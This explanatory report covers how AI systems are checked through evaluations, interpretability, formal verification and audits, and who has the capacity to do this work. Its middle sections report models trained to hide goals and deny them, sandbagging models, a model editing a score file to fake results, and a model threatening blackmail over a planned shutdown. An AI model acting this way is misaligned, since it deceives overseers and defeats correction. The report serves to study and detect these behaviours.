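# Institutional capacity for AI verification and interpretability research

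## What it takes to check an AI system, and who does it

AI verification and interpretability research is the work of finding out whether an AI system is safe and whether its developer's claims about it are true. Most of it concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, especially those from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Institutional capacity is the ability of organisations inside and outside these companies to do this work.

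A large language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every word that might come next. The model's weights are the fixed numbers used in the multiplications, and its activations are the intermediate results, which differ for every input. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, so no engineer chooses them. It compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

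The developer's code describes the layers and the training procedure. A competent programmer can read it but can't tell from it how the finished model will answer a question about medication, for example, because that depends on billions of weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of two papers by the company that makes Claude, states that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

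Even very small networks can be hard to check. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, gives an example that a reader can work by hand. The network has two inputs, three intermediate units and one output, and thirteen numbers define it. Each intermediate unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns any negative result into zero. With one set of weights, all of them 1, −1 or 0, the network returns the larger of its two inputs, and a patient reader can see why. Bollig's second set has values such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is much harder to see what the network computes. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, all close to the larger input. But for −5 and −3 the arithmetic gives 0.07, where the larger input is −3.

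### Four kinds of checking

Those three reassuring results amount to an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The second network passed because nobody had tested it on negative numbers.

Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Here that takes a minute. The second network's three intermediate units never go below zero, and it multiplies them by positive weights and then adds 0.07, so its output cannot be less than 0.07. It therefore gives the wrong answer for every pair of negative inputs. More tests might have revealed the failure, but not its cause.

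Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system meets a precisely stated property. The statement of the property is the specification. One for the second network could read: for any two inputs between 0 and 10, the output lies within 1 of the larger input. This happens to be true. Inside that square the error varies linearly across three triangles, so its extremes must sit at the triangles' corners, of which there are five, and the largest is 0.853, at inputs 10 and 0. Five sums settle infinitely many cases. They settle nothing about −5 and −3, which the specification left out. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. A verifier takes a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and determines whether

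∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)),

that is, whether some permitted input x leads to an output of the kind Q describes. If Q describes the forbidden outputs and no such x exists, the proof is complete.

The fourth kind of work is confirming a developer's disclosures. In this field, transparency means that a developer discloses how it built, tested and used a model. Somebody then has to compare the disclosure with test logs, internal records, staff accounts and the system itself. If a company sold the second network as "returns the larger of two numbers, tested and accurate", the checker would ask for all the tests, including any with negative numbers that the company left out.

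### One claim, checked four ways

The claim that a model does not hide its intentions from its users can be defined without a theory of machine minds. An intention can mean a stable tendency, produced by training, to steer towards some result. The model hides that intention if its answers deny or omit it when a user asks.

The obvious way to check an AI system for a hidden tendency is to ask about it, then set up situations in which it would show. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained further not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any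 guess named the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

The investigator had a generous ten guesses and knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the same agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. Still, the best method here missed more than four times in ten, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, describes a broader "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict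 risk in real use.

Interpretability should help in precisely the cases where a model's answers can't be trusted. Anthropic's researchers trained a variant of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the auxiliary models that score outputs during training. The variant tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept. In another case, Claude wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer, that it had worked out the cosine of a large number. Using their interpretability tools, the researchers found no sign of this calculation.

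Sheshadri and colleagues compared white-box tools, which need a model's weights and activations, with black-box tools, which need only prompts and replies. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One white-box tool, which pushes the activations towards honest answers, cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The results were poor partly because the AI investigator often failed to use a tool enough or to turn good evidence into a correct guess, so they don't show how well a trained person would do with the same tools. Even a skilled person could miss a hidden goal, because Anthropic says its own method captures only a fraction of the computation behind a short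 prompt.

Formal verification cannot check the claim until somebody writes it as mathematics. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one, and "hides its intentions" is much harder to define than "dog". *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves properties of an AI agent's actions, excludes truthfulness and non-deception because they depend on what the output means. Size is the other obstacle. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, all existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model. *BEAVER* (2025) acknowledges that the field generally considers sound verification infeasible at the scale of language models, but proposes a verifier for models with open weights.

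Proofs about the software around a model can limit the damage the model does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties that could feasibly be proved, for instance that an agent can operate only inside approved systems, or that limits on moving data out always hold. A model with a concealed aim would then have fewer ways to act on it. But such a proof shows only that the software meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from plain language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often misstate the intended meaning, which risks false assurance.

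The developer's own statements also need checking. Suppose a developer reports that it tested a system for deception before release and found none. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. A checker with the internal records can find this out and confirm that the developer looked where it said it looked. Judging whether the search could have detected deception again requires people who understand evaluation and interpretability.

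People trust strangers because employers, licensing boards, accountants and courts check them, and because people have long experience of how others behave when they lie. They have only a few years of experience with language models, and the institutions that check those models are even newer. These differences limit the otherwise fair objection, reported by Fortune (2025), that human minds are opaque too and everyone still depends on other people.

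### Three meanings of "verification"

Three professions use the word "verification" differently, which causes a lot of confusion. Computer scientists mean proof about software, as above. Auditors mean checking what a company says. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses models, systems or the organisations that run them. The audits they propose combine verification and evaluation, at several assurance levels that grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

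In the third meaning, which comes from arms control, verification is checking that states keep an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft of one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist. Their text would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², so much of its verification concerns where AI chips are and what they are running. It would also need people who understand models. Inspectors inside the training facility would have to confirm that the code uses only approved techniques before a monitored run could start, and a technical body could test the finished models. An appendix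 on what governments could do now, separate from the treaty articles, recommends investing in education and recruitment for AI monitoring, threat evaluation and safety research, and funding pilot verification projects, for instance with satellite data. It also recommends that governments identify the gaps between present and future expertise, look for experts in adjacent fields, and set up public or non-profit programmes to create expertise where none exists. A separate staged plan puts early research on verification methods in its first stage, before any limit on training applies. The recommendations on expertise include no numbers, budgets or deadlines.

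### The five components of capacity

Capacity for any of these kinds of checking means having skilled people, access to models, computing power, money, and a mandate to act, all at the same time.

Suppose a government wants a university group to test the claim about hidden intentions before a company releases a model. Without access, the group's interpretability specialists cannot read the model's activations and can only type prompts into the public product, once there is one. With access but no computing power, they can do little more. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a single Nvidia H100 chip, which cost roughly $31,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, holds 80. They put the number of weights in current models at hundreds of billions to trillions. The group also needs many runs. The design that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, with 56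 models, 13 tool set-ups and 16 repetitions, requires 11,648 investigations. If the group has chips and weights but no specialists, it will produce files of activations that nobody can interpret. Without money, the specialists take other jobs. If the group has everything except a mandate, it may find a concealed aim and have no way to make anyone respond, since, as Brundage and colleagues observe, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

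### Who does the work

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind check their own models and decide how much outsiders see of them. Universities train researchers and do much of their research on models whose weights anyone can download. Non-profits such as METR, which measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete, run tests and develop new methods. Auditing firms offer third-party audits, which are independent assessments of a developer's safety claims. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then addressed. Regulators apply the law to developers, as the EU AI Office does for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Funders, including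 governments, philanthropic foundations and the AI companies themselves, pay for the research and testing that no customer buys.

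## How much expert work interpretability takes

An interpretability investigation starts with a question about one piece of a model's behaviour and ends with a tested explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of a method they developed at Anthropic. In one simple example, they gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". They had made up the name, so the model had to work out the letters, and they wanted to know how.

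### Recording activations and finding features

The first job is to run a large amount of text through the model and save its activations, which is mostly data engineering. Suppose a model has 50 layers and each layer produces 5,000 activations per token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per activation, one token takes up 500 kilobytes and a billion tokens take up 500 terabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a free set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models. That is nearly 800,000 times the size of the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many weights as the largest Gemma 3 model, at 27 billion.

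The saved activations are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron, or unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a mixture of a few features from a very long list.

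Ameisen and colleagues used a successor, the cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder imitates what a layer's neurons do to their input, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects another, and in the cross-layer version each feature can contribute to all later layers as well. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ),

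where y^ℓ is the true output of the neurons in layer ℓ, ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's imitation, a_i^ℓ is the strength of feature i, and ‖W_i^ℓ‖ is the size of the effect that the feature has on the outputs. The first sum grows with every error and the second with every active feature. Somebody has to choose λ and c. If the penalty is too weak, there are too many active features to read; if it is too strong, the imitation loses part of the computation.

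Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours (nine days) on a single H100 chip. Training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B, using three times as much text, would take an estimated 3,844 hours (160 days). The team trained transcoders of several sizes, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The work requires engineers who can split a network across many chips, because a cross-layer transcoder needs far more traffic between chips than a simpler transcoder.

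The result is still a rough copy. When the team replaced the neurons of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts, though the team had excluded easy predictions from the test.

Once a transcoder exists, other people can reuse it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for the next stage, circuit tracing, on popular open-weight models. A university group that studies these models can avoid much of the expense, but an auditor with a new, unreleased model can do so only if the developer has trained a transcoder and is willing to share it.

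### Tracing and testing one answer

With the features in hand, the researchers go back to their prompt and compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w,

which is the strength of s on this prompt times the strength of the connection between the two. To make these contributions add up properly, the method corrects for the transcoder's errors on the prompt and holds the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one position in the text to another.

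Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes about 90% of the features and about 99.8% of the arrows, which reduces the explained behaviour by roughly a fifth. This often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows.

People do most of the remaining work. A researcher looks at the texts that activate a feature and the words it makes more likely, then writes a label. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The team merged them because only the word's first letter mattered here. In the finished diagram's three main paths, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own first letter in the right position, and together these promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the labeling and grouping. They found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones,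 and no automatic way of grouping features was good enough for all their cases.

Experts get labels wrong too. Researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 could check each feature's label against every possible sum of two-digit numbers, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary example texts. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Safety questions rarely allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect the many subtle variations of refusal to be much harder to label.

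The researchers then have to test the explanation, because the transcoder may reach the right output by a different method from the model's. They change features inside the model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. When they reversed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. When they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Somebody has to decide which features to change, in which layers and how strongly. The team usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the layers where the effect was largest. They call this kind of validation "very coarse". Their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers further on and much worse for distant ones.

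Writing up the results also takes judgement, because researchers have to reduce a graph of hundreds of features to a diagram that readers can follow. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their published accounts simplify an understanding that was already limited.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes "a few hours of human effort". At three hours each, a hundred such prompts would take one person 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The estimate comes from a summary for general readers, not a timed study, and it excludes training the transcoder. The people who made it invented the method and built their own viewer for it, so a newcomer would presumably be slower. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, eight of them core contributors, and its acknowledgements list other Anthropic teams that supported the models and the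 computing cluster.

Each graph explains a single output token, while a modern model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Researchers would not trace every token, but to choose the right ones they need a good idea of where the problem is. Anthropic expects to need better methods and perhaps help from AI. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes one attempt, in which a program groups the features and a person only approves a list of concepts. So far the program has handled short factual prompts on a small model, and its developers had not yet tested the groups by intervention.

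More hours don't always help. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph showed a feature for text that follows "(b)" but almost nothing about how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depends on attention. The researchers found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless". In another example, a user asked for malware, using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was transcoder error, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This failure matters because people who attack models often use unusual text.

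### Simpler tools

A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose she wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. She collects a few hundred of each and records the activations of one layer for every request. She then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for dangerous requests and low for harmless ones. This is ordinary statistics and doesn't require a transcoder, a graph or labelled features.

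Most of the labour in building a probe goes into the examples used to train it. If the dangerous requests in those examples are all longer than the harmless ones, the probe may learn to detect length instead of danger. A probe for danger also won't reveal a model's secret political loyalty that nobody thought to look for.

To steer a model, researchers take the difference between its activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and add it to the activations while the model runs to push its behavior toward one of the two. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested and can change how it behaves. In that work, on a Claude Sonnet model, simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

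A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, doesn't even need labelled examples. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations would shift the model's final layer, at the same position in the text or later, and average this over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

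Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations of layer ℓ at position t, h_final,t′ for those of the final layer at position t′, and E for the average. To read a layer, a researcher multiplies its current activations by J_ℓ and applies the model's normal output step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce at some point. A thousand prompts is very little text compared with the roughly one billion tokens that a transcoder needs for even a small model.

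Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives a simple example in which Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The list is quick to read, but someone still has to interpret it. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, also notes that researchers have claimed to read the minds of language models several times before.

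### What happens when people go looking

An auditing game tests whether experts can uncover a behaviour that another group has hidden in a model. Teams try to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a variant of Claude whose hidden goal was to exploit biases in its scoring models. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

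It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but one model and four teams are too few to separate skill from access or luck. In a second game from 2025, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Black-box access was not enough to identify these models. This is plausible, because a sandbagging model can give the same answers as a weak one. Even a skilled team may be unable to detect this kind of hidden behaviour without the weights and activations.

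These games require many people, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again and every new comparison of tools needs new auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator on their 56 models. Their results show where an auditor needs skill.

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the black-box tool that did best overall. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped the investigator find it. But when the investigator made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

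An auditor can't know in advance which tool will work, partly because that depends on how the developer trained the model. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the investigator was on average slightly less successful with white-box tools than with chat alone. Across all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type most resembles a future frontier model. They also suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in training.

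An investigator can also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Somebody who had seen models cheat in this way might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is hard to think of the right guess, though easy to check one. Steering models towards honesty caused the opposite problem. They often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

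The tools themselves took a lot of work. The autoencoders' raw output was too long and noisy for the investigator, so the researchers added several stages of filtering, which they refined on 12 of the models. A laboratory that publishes a new method has therefore not yet given auditors a tool they can use.

### Interpretability in tests before release

Some of this has reached the checks developers make before releasing a model. Anthropic describes a scenario from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, and "realistic" at the sentence where it decided on the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. The falsified file already proved misconduct,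 so the lens added only evidence about the motive. The fact that the scenario came from the audit also doesn't establish that the lens was part of the audit.

A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of what interpretability can add. The model plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this scenario. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with evaluation awareness and reran the scenario, the model threatened blackmail some of the time.

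An evaluator who saw only the replies would have passed the model. Switching off patterns could have disturbed the model in other ways, and Anthropic says only that the good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by awareness of the test. The experiment is still a reason to distrust the original result. It required white-box access and somebody who knew which patterns to remove, but not a complete explanation of how the model works.

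### The dispute over how much to invest

Anthropic calls interpretability one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become more cautious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team reports that it has moved away from reverse-engineering models, or trying to work out in full how they compute their answers. It now picks problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only if those fail.

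The team's head, Neel Nanda, helped found the field. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead" because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, quotes Nanda doubting that anyone will understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

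The published work supports his point about guarantees, because attribution graphs leave much of a model's computation unexplained. But the blackmail scenario shows that a method can be useful without guaranteeing anything. The benchmark results also favour trying simple methods first, since the best tool didn't use the model's internals. Sandbagging weakens the case for this approach, because prompting alone didn't expose it.

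One critic of the pragmatic approach, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, accepts that pure research is hard to defend when time seems short, but objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by a chosen performance measure. This objection has some merit, because a tool can improve a score for reasons that nobody understands, and may then fail on the next model.

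The Jacobian lens offers some support to both sides. It came from a comparison with a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, an unlikely source for an auditing tool, yet it takes far fewer resources than a transcoder. A funder can't infer from one success, however, how many such projects fail. The DeepMind team does allow for curiosity-driven exploration, but asks researchers to set a time limit on it and then check what they have found on a proxy task.

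## How much expert work formal verification takes

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments and wants to limit each one to $100. A programmer writes a function that every request has to pass through:

cap(x) = x if x ≤ 100, and 100 otherwise.

To verify it, someone first writes the specification, ∀x: cap(x) ≤ 100, which means that for every request x the function returns at most 100. Next comes a model of the function, a description of it in the language of a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a formal proof). The proof itself has two cases. If x is at most 100, the function returns x, which is within the limit. Otherwise it returns 100, which is also within the limit. In the proof assistant Lean, all of this takes a few lines:

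```
def cap (x : Int) : Int := if x ≤ 100 then x else 100

theorem cap_le (x : Int) : cap x ≤ 100 := by
  unfold cap
  split <;> omega
```

The first line is the model, the line that begins with "theorem" is the specification, and the rest is the proof. The command "split" separates the two cases, and "omega" does the arithmetic in each. If the first line ended with 101, Lean would reject the proof.

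The proof covers every whole number, but it doesn't show that the specification is what the company needs. A function that always returns 0 meets the same specification, although no payment would go through. The agent can also make two payments of $100, because the limit applies to each payment, not the total.

The model of the program can be wrong too. Suppose the company has the program check that past spending plus the new request is at most $100. Lean's integers can be any size, but many programs use 32-bit signed integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647 and then typically wrap around to negative values. If an agent that had spent $60 requested $2,147,483,647, the sum would be negative and the program would approve the payment. A proof about Lean's integers would not rule this out.

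### What it cost to verify seL4

seL4 is the usual reference case for how much work formal verification takes. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C follow its specification.

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, defines what each operation does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is what runs. The team proved that the executable specification follows the abstract one and that the C program follows the executable one. This took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C, including libraries and generated proofs.

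Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must still be true after every operation. For instance, if each item in a list points to the next and previous items, the two sets of pointers must always match. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of them dependent on one another, and had to show that no operation in the kernel could break them.

| Work | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines of C |
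|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 | 1.03 |
| Proving seL4 itself correct | 11 | 1.26 |
| Proving a similar new kernel correct (estimate) | 6 | 0.69 |

The 20 person-years spent on tools and proof come to about half a working day per line of C. The team later put the combined cost of the kernel and proof at $362 per line. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares its work with conventional certification to a high security standard, for which the industry's rule of thumb is $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gives $10,000, a typing error that the team later corrected.) The proof was cheap by that comparison, but the team reported its own costs and the certification figure is a rule of thumb.

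Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code that other methods had missed. Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had found 16 others before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Changes to verified code can require a lot of new proof work. An operation that combined several existing ones took the team a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that re-verification took about a person-year. A frontier developer that rewrites its software every week would therefore do best to verify small parts that rarely change.

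In the 2009 proof, the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct. Extending the proof to the compiled program took another two person-years and meant that users no longer had to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still runs functional and performance tests, partly because some of the kernel's code is assumed to be correct in the proof.

This kind of proof can help contain an AI agent. Once the team had proved the C code correct, it needed only 7.4 more person-months to prove that no program can change data without authorisation, because it could work from the much simpler abstract specification. The corresponding proof about reading data took 41 person-months. With a kernel like this and the right permissions, an agent's program cannot alter another program's memory, whatever the model produces. But the kernel cannot detect that an email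 the agent is allowed to send is fraudulent.

Verifying all the software around a model would be much harder. At the rate the team estimated for a second kernel, a million lines of code would take 690 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, since a larger program has more invariants and more operations that could break each one.

### Proving something about the network

A trained network has no readable code to compare with a design, so specifications for networks usually concern inputs and outputs. The standard one is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the answer the same. Let f be a network that gives each possible label i a score f_i, let x be an image, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any of its colour values. The property is

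∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ argmax_i f_i(x′) = argmax_i f_i(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest difference between the two images in any single value, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. If the network recognises a stop sign, it must still do so after any change of at most ε per value.

A colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. A verifier can't try them all, so it calculates a range for each unit of the network. If the sum entering a unit lies between −1 and 2, and the unit turns negative numbers into zero, its output lies between 0 and 2. The verifier uses each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the verifier has proved that the network labels all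 of these images correctly.

Often the ranges are too wide to settle the question, because they include combinations of values that can't occur together. The verifier then splits a unit into two cases, one where the incoming sum is negative and one where it is positive, and recalculates the ranges for each. Each split can double the number of cases, so fifty undecided units could produce 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

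Faster chips and better programming help, but a puzzle called 3-SAT gives a theoretical reason to think the difficulty will remain. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Nobody knows a method that solves all large 3-SAT puzzles in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

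A small network can contain such a puzzle. Let true be 1 and false be 0. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three variables is true, and 0 if none is. Inputs to a network can also lie between 0 and 1, but x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the specification can exclude "half-true" inputs by requiring this to be zero. If one unit checks each clause, some permitted input satisfies them all exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was quick on every network would therefore be quick on every 3-SAT puzzle.

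The field's annual competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, half of them with a solution. The organisers know the answers, so they can use these networks to catch bugs in the verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 tools did on these and many other problems. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

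*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the largest network had 138 million weights, no more than the largest the year before. A frontier model with a trillion weights would be over 7,000 times as large.

Even that ratio overstates what verifiers can do. The 138-million-weight network classifies images, and some of the problems set for it change only a single pixel. Another network has up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. Language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. The two networks in the competition's transformer test have at most 76,000 weights. To make them checkable, their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

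Verification is slow even on networks trained to make it easier. Across six such image classifiers, the verification tool α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. One classifier labeled 83.5% of the original images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label stayed correct under every permitted change for only 66.0%. The share of timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3% on a wider version of the same network.

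The tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline case can come out differently on a real machine. The organisers hope eventually to require every claim that no counterexample exists to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

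Verifying networks that process language also requires deciding what counts as a small change. One test in the competition uses networks with about 4,000 weights that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence and turned each rewording into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points and used the verifier to try to prove that everything inside the box gets the same label. The proof does not cover rewordings that land outside the box, and nobody can list every way of asking the question. The designers suggest using such verified networks as filters for larger systems, which is realistic but leaves the large model itself unverified.

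### Guaranteed safe AI

A group of researchers has proposed proving what an AI system will do to its surroundings, which is a more direct safety property than robustness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, and names the three parts that produce it. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate. The guarantee can be a probability:

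P(the system violates S, according to W) ≤ δ,

where S is the specification, W the world model and δ a small number.

Suppose an AI system plans the heating of a chemical reactor. The world model would consist of equations for the temperature, with a range for every quantity that engineers don't know exactly. The specification might require the temperature to stay below 200 °C. Before the plant carries out a plan, the verifier has to prove that the plan keeps the temperature below the limit for every value in those ranges. If the verifier can't, a simple conventional controller takes over. Nobody needs to understand or verify the network that produced the plan.

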